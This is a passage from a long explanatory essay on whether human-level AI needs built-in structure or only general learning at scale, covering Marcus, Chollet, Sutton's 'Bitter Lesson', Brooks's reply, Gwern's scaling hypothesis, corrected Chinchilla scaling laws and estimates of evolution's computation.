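These experiments show that a small genome can store a good deal of competence, but not that a learner needs to inherit it, because ordinary gradient descent had to find the good weights before the small network could compress them. The compression was also mostly a few hundredfold or less, far below the factor of 600,000 in Zador's calculation.

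Later work addresses the claim about faster learning more directly. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies a genomic bottleneck to recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, and reports that they solve two kinds of task more efficiently and cope better as the tasks become more complex. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, report that simulated evolution made learning faster, but the journal eLife called the evidence incomplete in the assessment it published with the paper.

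### Marcus and Chollet on what should be innate

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants machines to start with a fairly small set of abstract abilities. His list in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) included representing objects, places and causes, telling an individual from its kind, and operating on variables. In the same paper, he disputed that the game-playing program AlphaZero had started from a blank slate.

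The last item is explained by an earlier experiment in which Marcus trained a simple network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which always end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it tended to put 0 at the end. A program with a variable for "whatever the input is" would copy any number correctly. Marcus concluded that neural networks need symbols of this kind, and in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) he called for hybrids that combine learning with explicit reasoning and stored knowledge. In a conversation for the World Science Festival, he said it was always obvious that more data would improve language models, but that approximating how people use words would not be enough for general intelligence.

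In a July 2025 essay, Marcus argued that recent language models had vindicated the hybrid approach because they did better when they could write and run code. Code is symbolic, so this supports his view that symbols are useful. It gives less support to the view that they must be innate, since a general learner learned to write the code from examples.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, was more concerned with how to measure intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its priors, its experience and how difficult it is to generalise from them. Leaving out the weights that Chollet attaches to different tasks and skill levels, the measure is roughly an average over many tasks of

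generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

If two systems with the same priors reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, one after ten hours of practice and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. He counts both priors and experience because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill by writing in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, and skill gained in either way doesn't show that the system can handle something new.

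Baum and Marcus treat built-in structure as a source of intelligence, while Chollet controls for it when measuring intelligence, so that a machine gets no credit for what its designers already knew. He still accepts the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory that people have innate "core knowledge", a set of assumptions about objects, agents, numbers and space, and he designed his ARC puzzles to require no other prior knowledge. The harder version that he and his colleagues released in 2025 kept this restriction.

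His definition also separates how intelligent a system is from whether its training is affordable. A system that needed an enormous amount of training to match human performance would count as inefficient, and so not very intelligent, but the training might still be affordable.

Baum, Zador, Marcus and Chollet believe that a learner needs some built-in preferences. So do most advocates of general learning, because, as Zador notes, the no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learning method does badly on some kinds of data. They disagree about how much is needed. Baum proposes many specialised modules, which require the most built-in structure and are the hardest for engineers to copy. The abilities Marcus proposes and the core knowledge Chollet proposes are few enough to list, so engineers could try to build them in directly. Zador combines specific innate behaviours with general wiring rules,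 and thinks engineers may find the rules by studying real brains or by automatic search.

### Whether the genome is too small

One objection is that a genome of under a gigabyte can't hold much knowledge. On this view, the genome specifies a general learner that gets nearly all its knowledge from experience. A comment on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* compares the genome to the source code of a machine-learning project, which may be tiny even though the network it trains has terabytes of weights.

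Brain anatomy gives this reply some support. Antikythera's *Ourselves* notes that the parts of the cortex that handle sensation and movement have surprisingly similar structure and wiring. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the view that the brain has many evolved modules with the view that it is mainly a general learner, and describes the second as more popular in computational neuroscience. Zador also cites the similarity between the visual and auditory cortex, but takes it as a sign that evolution found wiring rules good enough to reuse.

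The genome is too small to hold an encyclopaedia of innate knowledge, but it could hold many biases that help a child learn. If Baum's figure of 80 million bits is right, and Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that people share about a million concepts, the genome would have only 80 bits for each concept, or about ten typed letters, even if none were used for building a body. But 80 million bits is plenty for a long list of biases, such as a tendency to look at faces, and each could greatly reduce what a child has to learn. Marcus made a similar point in *The Birth of the Mind* (2004), arguing that a modest number of genes can build a complex brain because they act like program instructions that the body uses repeatedly.

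Comparing the size of the genome with the number of connections in an adult brain can also be misleading. The number of connections doesn't measure how much a person has learned, since a perfectly regular grid of 100 trillion connections would store almost no information.

### Engineers in place of evolution

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a different objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), where AGI means artificial general intelligence. He agrees with Baum that simulating evolution is an unlikely way to build a human-level machine, but he thinks engineers can write the learning algorithm themselves. He compares the genome to a project's source code, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and evolution to the engineers.

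Byrnes argues that automatic search is best at finding programs that are complicated but quick to run, because it has to run its candidates many times. Image classifiers fit this description, but learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles and may take weeks to run. If every candidate had to learn common sense about the world from scratch, a single trial could take months. The search would then get perhaps a few dozen bits of feedback during a project, enough to adjust some settings but not to invent a new method. He adds that people invented every well-known learning algorithm, much as they designed aircraft by studying birds rather than by repeating the evolution of flight.

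A possible answer in Baum's writings is that the mind has too many ingenious parts for people to design. Byrnes also thinks the brain has several distinct learning systems, but he points out that programmers have already combined many such components, for example in AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. They disagree mainly about how many parts remain and how hard those parts are to understand. Past inventions can't settle this, because no human-designed algorithm had produced human-level intelligence when Byrnes wrote.

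He acknowledged that training might produce a network that already knows a great deal and can keep learning without further changes to its weights, which would weaken his case. He accepted that the language model GPT-3 did part of this, but doubted that it could keep adding to its knowledge indefinitely. In a January 2025 review of the "sharp left turn" debate, he again concluded that human evolution is a poor analogy for building AGI.

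Another reply to Baum is that ordinary training already finds the compact programs he thought were out of reach. *Deep learning as program synthesis* argues that deep learning does something like a feasible search for programs, but presents this as a hypothesis that still needs a formal theory. The argument depends on whether gradient descent passes the test Baum set for any automatic method, which is to prefer compact solutions to memorised ones.

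In *Open Mind*, an essay in The New Yorker, Somers (2025) even draws on Baum's account of thought to argue that AI is thinking. According to Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, Somers partly credits Baum for the idea that thinking means using a compressed model of the world to make predictions, and finds that language models do something similar when they predict the next word. Even if Somers is right, the models may still have benefited from evolution, because they learned from text written by people. Hsu suggested in 2009 that the best hope for AI was to use what evolution had already found.

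## The view that general learning at scale suffices

Marcus wanted machines to start with a few abstract abilities, such as representing objects and places. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found modern reinforcement learning, thinks researchers should leave machines to discover even these. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation had eventually done best, by a large margin.

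### The argument of "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton's argument has four premises:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so researchers who look slightly beyond the length of a typical project will have far more of it.
2. Building in knowledge competes with finding ways to use computation. It takes up researchers' time, and it tends to complicate methods in ways that make them harder to scale.
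3. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off and the knowledge can even hold back further progress.
4. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.

He concludes that search and learning win in the long run, even though built-in knowledge usually looks better during any single project.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose a hand-coded program gets 10% of cases wrong and adding more rules barely helps. A learning program starts at 20%, and each doubling of its computation removes a tenth of its remaining errors, so it catches up after about 6.6 doublings. If the price of computation halves every two years, that takes 13 years, and a researcher with a three-year grant would do better to write rules. If the price halves only every ten years, catching up takes 66 years.

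Sutton's evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In vision, researchers once programmed systems to look for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features. Neural networks that learn their own features have since done much better.

*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, a 2025 blog post, points out that these four fields all have clear goals and plentiful data. A chess program either wins or doesn't, and people can check a transcript against a recording. Few companies can define good work so exactly, or record everything that goes into producing it. Sutton's history is therefore good evidence about tasks with a clear score, but weaker evidence about other tasks.

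The second premise is also a generalisation about how researchers behave. Sutton accepted that using knowledge and using computation need not conflict, but said that they tend to in practice.

### A soft reading and a hard reading

People cite the essay for two claims. The weaker claim is that general methods have repeatedly overtaken hand-coded ones as computation became cheaper. The stronger claim is that researchers can reach human-level AI just by scaling up existing methods with more computation.

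The essay supports the soft reading. Sutton drew his lesson from past cases in which someone also had to find a way to use the extra computation. He did not estimate how much computation human-level ability would take, or claim that any method available in 2019 would reach it. The falling price of computation doesn't settle whether one would, because a method that needs a trillion times more computation than people can afford would become affordable only after 40 halvings of the price, or 80 years at one halving every two years.

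Sutton's advice about the future went beyond the soft reading. He thought the contents of minds were too complex to write down, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. He thought they should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such things. This is a direct rejection of Marcus's list.

His own example from vision fits this advice badly, since the successful networks he described still used convolution, which has a symmetry built in. His history shows that learning outperformed elaborate hand-coded knowledge, but it doesn't show that learning works better without a few well-chosen assumptions.

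### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection was that machine learning shifts human work rather than removing it. People designed convolution because objects can appear anywhere in a picture, and Brooks thought that making a network learn this itself would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. People also have to choose a suitable network and training procedure for most problems, and collect and label the examples.

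One of Brooks's examples was a stop sign with pieces of tape on it, which a network for self-driving cars mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. But the colour of an object is related in a complicated way to the colour that a camera records, and the network had not learned this relationship from tens of millions of training images. Researchers could create a data set to teach it, but Brooks thought this would be building in knowledge just as much as programming a stage to correct the colours.

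Brooks was right that people still supply much of what AI needs, but Sutton never claimed that AI could do without human invention. They disagree about which kind of work is worth doing. A rule about stop signs helps only with stop signs, while a better training method can help with every task that uses it. Labelled images fall in between, because people can reuse them to train better networks later but need new ones for each new kind of task. A comment under Brooks's post suggested building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, but added that it is not at all obvious how to do this.

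Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper. He reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. He added that faster machines used more power, and estimated that the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He expected the cost of training to exclude even large university departments, and called this unsustainable. His alternative lesson was that researchers should judge a solution by everything it requires, including human ingenuity and energy.

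Training runs have still grown more than a thousandfold, from about 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5 × 10²⁶ in the largest published estimate as of September 2025. Much of the increase came from companies buying more chips, which is consistent with what Brooks said about the chips themselves. Sutton's first premise should therefore cover how much people are willing to spend as well as the price of computation, and spending can't grow at that rate for long.

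### The scaling hypothesis

Supporters of general learning disagree about what to scale. One group wants to scale pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of mostly human-made data before it trains on particular tasks. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued for this in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which he wrote after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020.

According to Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis, researchers need only find an architecture that works in much the same way on every kind of data, then train larger and larger networks. On this view, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Under the weak scaling hypothesis, which Gwern attributed to the AI company DeepMind, researchers must still work out the brain's modules one by one, although each module will improve with scale. Only the weak hypothesis allows for Baum's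 many ingenious modules.

Gwern's argument for pretraining starts from what a model has to know to predict text. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits to correct its guess for each character. Once it learns how often each letter and space occurs, it needs about 5 bits. Learning words and punctuation brings this down to 3 or 4 bits, and at about 2 bits its sentences begin to make sense. Gwern puts the human figure at about 0.7 bits. Once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can improve only by learning harder ones, such as what happens to ice cream in a freezer or whether a character in a story is still alive.

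This suggests an answer to Baum's question about what would stop an automatic method from memorising its examples. Gwern thinks a network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space it needs for a general method of addition, so with little data it is easier to memorise. The internet contains far more sums than that, so a network that trains on enough of it will do better by learning to add. The same may hold for more abstract skills. Gwern offered this as a suggestion while researchers were still debating the question.

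He had doubted the argument before GPT-3. Many methods can solve any problem in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. Learning to reason from text might have required more text than exists, or models might have kept absorbing facts without learning to reason.

GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind. It was 117 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern had expected the gains from scale to start fading by about 100 billion parameters (weights), but at 175 billion the error was still falling along the earlier trend. This is strong evidence that scaling worked over that range, but it does not show that the trend continues to human-level ability, as the strong scaling hypothesis claims. GPT-3 also learned from human writing, so it is unclear how much of its ability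 came from the general method.

### A formula for the error

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute. The best-known one for language models comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They measured the training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and fitted the formula

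*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the error in predicting the next token, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The term *A*/*N*^α shrinks as the model grows, and *B*/*D*^β shrinks as the data grows. Some error, *E*, would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next.

The published constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the formula gives

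1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, which takes about a hundred times the compute, it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

An error of 1.94 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about one in seven, taking the geometric mean. At 1.81 the probability is about one in six. A hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the error that scaling can remove, but lowers the total by only 6%.

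But the constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered most of the data from a published graph and refitted the formula. DeepMind's researchers then confirmed that their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. They had also rounded the constants in the paper, which inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical data set. The original fit implied an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected fit gives about 20, which is the ratio that DeepMind used for Chinchilla and that its other two methods supported.

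| Constants | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Ten times both | Unlimited parameters and data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Published in 2022 | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.69 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 1.97 | 1.89 | 1.82 |

The original constants predict an error of 1.81 for a model ten times the size of Chinchilla trained on ten times the data. The corrected estimate puts the floor at 1.82, so no model of any size would quite reach 1.81. That difference means little, because the corrected floor has a standard error of about 0.03, but the two fits imply very different amounts of room for improvement.

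Later work has questioned the formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that it fitted the Chinchilla data relatively poorly compared with more flexible statistical methods, although both led to similar recommendations for dividing compute between parameters and data. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) objected to adding separate terms for parameters and data. Doing so implies that a given increase in data lowers the error by the same amount regardless of model size, but they found that increasing model size and data together brings an extra gain.

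Videau and colleagues corrected this by raising the sum of the two terms to a further power. On the three largest runs in their own collection, which they had left out of the fit, predictions of the error were off by an average of 0.7%, down from 5.2%. On the largest runs in another collection, the average fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. At the scale of today's largest models, the old and new formulas give estimates of the best ratio of data to parameters that differ by a factor of a hundred.

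Both formulas assume that the error keeps falling towards a floor as models and data grow. A good fit supports this over the range of the experiments, which went up to 25 billion parameters, but it can't rule out a plateau at larger sizes.

### Why lower error is not human-level ability

Even an exact scaling law would predict only how well a model guesses text, not the point at which the model could do a person's job.

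One difficulty is that the error is an average over all the text, most of which is easy to predict. A tiny fall in the average could therefore reflect an important new ability, while a larger one might reflect only better knowledge of trivia. Gwern gives the example of a sentence that refers to a woman called Janelle as "he". Any reader would notice the mistake, but a model that always chose the right pronoun would improve its average by less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guessed. He estimates that subtler failures, such as calling someone dead ten sentences after saying they were alive, make a difference of less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

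A model's abilities are hard to judge from its average prediction error. Chinchilla's error of 1.94 nats per token equals 2.8 bits. An English token has about four characters, so this is roughly 0.7 bits per character, the same figure Gwern gives for people. Yet Chinchilla got about a third of the questions wrong on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

The match is approximate, because the texts differ and the human figure is uncertain. Claude Shannon's 1951 experiments, in which people guessed the next letter, gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. Gwern's claim was also about a model that predicts every passage as well as a person does, but a model can match people on average while doing much worse on passages that need careful thought.

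The formula also doesn't predict which abilities will appear next. Gwern wrote that he didn't know what a further fall in error would bring, and knew of nobody who did. He put GPT-3's error at about half of GPT-2's, but he seems to have measured GPT-2 in bits and GPT-3 in natural units, which are about 1.44 times larger. If so, the error fell by only about a quarter, and GPT-3's new abilities came with an even smaller improvement in prediction than he thought.

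### More compute and better algorithms

Models improve because people use more compute and because they find better ways to use it. For example, Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, but it had a quarter of the parameters and trained on four times as much data, and it did better on a wide range of tests. By the corrected formula, a model that kept Gopher's ratio of parameters to data would need about 1.9 times as much compute to match Chinchilla's error.

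The best ratio of training data to model size also depends on the aim. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising error on a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on more tokens, because it costs less to run.

In December 2025, the research institute Epoch AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collected estimates of how quickly algorithms improve, which ranged from about 3 to 60 times a year. At a rate of 3, a developer could get the same result a year later with a third of the compute. Over two years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 9 at the low rate and 3,600 at the high one.

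The estimates differ so much partly because some measure the compute needed to reach a fixed error on text, while others measure the compute needed to match an older model's test scores. Test scores also improve when developers choose better data or add more training after pretraining, so the second kind of estimate can show much faster progress.

Epoch AI also concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model. This is evidence against the hard reading, under which developers only need to add compute.

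Whether better algorithms count against the soft reading depends on the kind of improvement. A better way of dividing compute between parameters and data contains no facts about chemistry or law, so it is the kind of general improvement Sutton recommends. Training exercises that specialists write for one profession are closer to hand-coded knowledge, even if a general method learns from them. The yearly estimates can include both, so they can't show which kind contributes more. It would help to know how much each improvement raises performance on tasks its designers never considered.

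Either kind of improvement makes human-level performance cheaper to reach. Better algorithms therefore support the claim that human-level performance can become affordable, but they weaken the claim that existing methods need only more compute.

### Learning from experience

The other group of supporters thinks that human data is the wrong thing to scale. Silver and Sutton (2025) make this case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. (David Silver led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo.) They accept that imitating people has produced very versatile systems, but argue that the most useful human data is running out and that human data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. They want agents to learn mainly from data the agents generate by acting and observing what happens.

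Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, while a proof checker verified its work.

Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the measured consequences of an agent's actions. At present an expert often judges an agent's answer before anyone has tried it, so the agent can't learn a good strategy that the expert fails to recognise. A fitness assistant's reward could instead be based on changes in the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user would choose the goal, and their feedback would adjust how the system combines these measurements.

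Systems trained with reinforcement learning had already beaten people at backgammon, Go and several video games, but Silver and Sutton concede that those systems never progressed from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems. They expect agents that can operate computers and reason in language to do so.

AlphaProof is limited evidence for this. It started from human proofs, and software can check a proof quickly and reliably. A health assistant would have to wait months for results that many other things also affect. Silver and Sutton themselves note that physical experience takes time, and suggest that this may slow AI's self-improvement.

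In 2026 Sutton explained more precisely what he thinks language models lack. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his view that discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention. In his view, a generative model produces plenty of variation but lacks what Newell and Simon called a test, because it can't evaluate its new ideas on its own.

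The test can come from a person, a proof checker or a computer program that either runs or crashes. Sutton therefore regards AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as capable of true discovery. Claude Code runs on a language model trained on human text, so his condition allows such models as parts of a larger system.

His own plan, called OaK for "options and knowledge", relies much less on human data. An option is a learned way of bringing about some situation, such as being at the airport, and the knowledge consists of predictions about what will follow. An agent with both could plan a journey in a few large steps without considering every movement. It would invent its own subproblems by picking out features of its situation and learning how to bring each one about, and the results would help it form more abstract features. *The OaK Architecture* (2025),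 a summary from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, adds that every component keeps learning and that the system also learns how quickly to adjust each weight.

Sutton presented OaK at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. According to the Chinese news report *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton* (Hu, 2026), he described three-dimensional space and the laws of physics as details of one particular world, and said an agent should discover them from its actions, observations and rewards. He admitted that he could not yet build the system and said that artificial general intelligence might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

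That month he also announced a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. The company's long-term goal is a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts, the same figure Brooks gave for the brain.

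This differs greatly from the hard reading of his essay and is less optimistic than the 2025 paper, in which he and Silver wrote that existing technology, with the right choice of algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast about Oak Lab, Sutton put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argued that an agent can never finish learning about the world because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Silver has also left Google DeepMind and started a company, Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup*).

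Nobody has built a complete OaK agent, so its results can't be compared with those of pretrained models. Such an agent would also have to learn by trial and error much of what a language model learns from human writing, and Sutton has not shown how much computation that would take.

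## How much computation would search without structure need?

An agent that learns by trial and error uses computation on every trial, so the total it needs depends on how much it learns from each one. In the worst case, each trial reveals only whether it succeeded, and the agent knows nothing else about the problem. It then has to try one candidate after another, like a thief trying combinations on a well-made safe.

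### Trying every program

When the candidates are computer programs, some never stop running, so a solver can't wait for each one to finish before starting the next. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published a way round this in 1973. His universal search runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for every extra bit of its length. A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time, and a 20-bit program about a millionth. Whenever a program produces a candidate solution, the solver tests it.

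If some program ℓ bits long produces a solution in *T* steps, including the check, universal search will find a solution within about

2^ℓ × *T*

steps. For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, this comes to about a billion. For a 100-bit program with the same running time, it comes to about 10³³.

Levin later recalled that Andrei Kolmogorov's work on measuring information had led him to a method that is optimal, up to a constant factor, for any search problem. The factor is 2^ℓ, which counts as constant because it depends on the program and not on the particular problem it solves. Achille and Soatto (2025) point out in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that this factor can still be astronomically large.

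The largest published estimate for a training run is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 2⁸⁹. If testing a candidate took a single operation, that budget would cover programs up to about 89 bits long, just enough to store the text "hello world". Real tests take far more operations. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates that the human brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each candidate had to run at that rate for one second, the same budget would cover programs only up to about 39 bits long. Multiplying the budget by a thousand would add only ten bits.

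Estimates of the length of the program behind human intelligence are far higher than this. *Information content of human intelligence and life* (Smith, 2006) gives one of the lowest, 6 or 81 kilobytes, depending on how much of a cell's chemistry carries information. Smith estimated the information in the network of molecules that directs a cell's growth, and attributed 2% of it to whatever makes humans intelligent. Six kilobytes is about 48,000 bits, so there are about 2 to the power 48,000 possible programs of that length, a number with more than 14,000 digits. The 2% is little more than a guess, but even a much smaller share would leave too many programs to search.

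A very short program might count as intelligent if its running time is ignored. Smith's companion paper, *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)*, constructs one that meets his formal definition, but he says it would run for a very long time before doing anything interesting. Universal search could find such a program early and gain nothing, because a small program length ℓ doesn't help when the running time *T* is enormous.

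### What experience can save

Universal search needs less computation if the solver has a better language for writing programs. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, observed in the 1980s that a solver with experience of earlier tasks can describe useful programs in fewer bits by reusing parts of old solutions. Each bit saved halves the computation needed for the search. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver applies this principle to a series of tasks, using its earlier solutions where it can.

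Achille and Soatto derive the most that experience can save:

log₂(speed-up) = *I*(*h* : *D*)

Here *h* is the solution, *D* is the training data, and *I*(*h* : *D*) is the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of the solution. If a solution takes 100 bits to describe and 60 of them can be worked out from the data, the search shrinks from about 10³⁰ candidates to about 10¹². Bennett and Dietterich described the same gain as knowledge moving from the test into the generator, and the formula expresses it in bits.

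Achille and Soatto also prove that the saving can't exceed the complexity of whatever produced the data. If a 50-bit program generates every training example, no amount of training on them can save more than 50 bits. This complicates Baum's emphasis on short programs. A compact rule may generalise well, but a solver facing unfamiliar tasks benefits from a large stock of facts and methods, including some that were useless for its training tasks.

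These theorems describe the best possible learner on tasks where someone has supplied a reliable test, but they don't show that any practical method performs nearly as well. Achille and Soatto warn that a model with enough computation could pass its tests by brute force without acquiring any transferable skill, so they would judge intelligence by success per unit of time or compute.

### Counting evolution's work

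Evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence without a designer. Several authors have therefore used evolution's total computation as a guide to how much computation a search with little built-in knowledge would need, but they have counted different things toward that total.

Baum's 2008 count of 10⁴⁴ creatures is well above the range of 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ that *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites from his 2004 book. The higher figure makes sense only if nearly all the creatures are microbes. About 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells are alive today, and if a new generation had replaced them every two hours for four billion years, the total would be about 10⁴⁴.

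Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead, because an engineer who imitated evolution would have to simulate brains to test them. They assumed that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Simulating one neuron for a second takes between about 1 and 10¹⁰ operations, depending on the level of detail. They concluded that simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take a computer that performs between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The lower figure looks like a mistake, since one operation per neuron per second gives 10³⁴.

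Cotra wanted to know when developers could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her "evolution anchor" is the total computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, break it down as

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations a second = 10⁴¹ operations.

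A billion years is closer to 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, but a factor of three hardly matters here. The 10⁴ is a guess at the computing power of the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes Cotra's explanation that small animals have always vastly outnumbered large ones, so the average ancestor was probably tiny. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives her figure as 10⁴⁵, but her report gives 10⁴¹.

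The table compares these figures with the largest training run. It converts Shulman and Bostrom's published rates into totals for the year, and adds an upper limit that Smith calculated by assuming that every atom on Earth took part in a new arrangement every nanosecond for a billion years.

| Quantity | Figure | As a power of 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Operations in the largest training run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2⁸⁹ |
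| Operations in all nervous systems (Cotra's estimate) | 10⁴¹ | 2¹³⁶ |
| Operations to simulate all neurons (Shulman and Bostrom's) | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | 2¹²⁸ to 2¹⁷¹ |
| Creatures that have lived (Baum's) | 10⁴⁴ | 2¹⁴⁶ |
| Arrangements of Earth's atoms (Smith's ceiling) | 3 × 10⁷⁵ | 2²⁵⁰ |

The table lists a thousand creatures for every operation in a nervous system because Baum's total of 10⁴⁴ creatures includes microbes, which have no neurons and so add nothing to Cotra's total of 10⁴¹ operations. If a nematode-like animal lives for about three days, Cotra's total corresponds to some 4 × 10³¹ lives, more than a trillion times fewer than Baum's. This difference doesn't make either number wrong. An engineer should count microbes if they think the genetic code and the cell were part of the problem, and leave them out if they think the problem began with neurons.

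### How much of that work an engineer would have to repeat

If repeating evolution took 10⁴¹ operations, it would need about 2 × 10¹⁴ times as much computation as the largest training run. Astral Codex Ten cites 3.6-fold annual growth in training compute. At that rate, the gap would take about 26 years to close, but sustaining the rate would require spending to keep growing implausibly fast.

Engineers could skip much of evolution's work, though. Shulman and Bostrom note that a great deal of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defenses against parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. An engineer could select directly for reasoning and might judge a candidate long before the end of its natural lifespan. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and knew of no good way to choose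 between them. Saving 15 orders of magnitude would bring Cotra's figure within reach, while saving 5 would leave it at about two billion times the largest training run.

Sempere objects that the estimate leaves out the world in which the animals lived. Ahuja and Schmidt collected attempts to estimate how much computation simulating that world would take. Sempere's own figures range from 5 × 10²⁷ to at least 4 × 10²⁹ operations, which would be negligible compared with 10⁴¹. Another critic proposed simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, which would take 10⁶⁰. Ege Erdil derived 10⁴⁵ from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun, assuming that nature computes as efficiently as physics allows. When Ahuja and Schmidt substituted the efficiency of a human body or brain, the same method gave 2 × 10⁴⁰ or 6 × 10⁴⁰.

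The huge range comes mostly from disagreement about how faithful the simulation must be. Shulman and Bostrom thought intelligence would probably evolve more efficiently in an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning than in a close copy of nature. That is plausible, but such an environment would contain human knowledge about which problems are worth solving, as Baum's proposal did.

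Baum's conclusion that evolution can't have worked by blind enumeration holds on any of these figures. If every one of Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations had tested a different program, the search would have covered programs of up to 136 bits. Smith's ceiling allows 250 bits. When he extended his calculation from the Earth over a billion years to the observable universe over its whole age, the ceiling rose only to 360 bits. The bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* has one of the smallest genomes of any free-living organism, and that genome contains over a million bits.

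Evolution got so far because it could build on partial success. Suppose that, as in the faulty safe, a click had signalled each correct bit of the program in human DNA, which Baum puts at 80 million bits. The search would have needed about 80 million tests instead of 2 to the power 80 million. Evolution's feedback was less clear, since the effect of one mutation often depends on others. But the example shows why the number of possible programs is a poor guide to how much computation it takes to find a good one. With informative tests, a search can take little computation in a space of any size that matters here.

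### One successful planet

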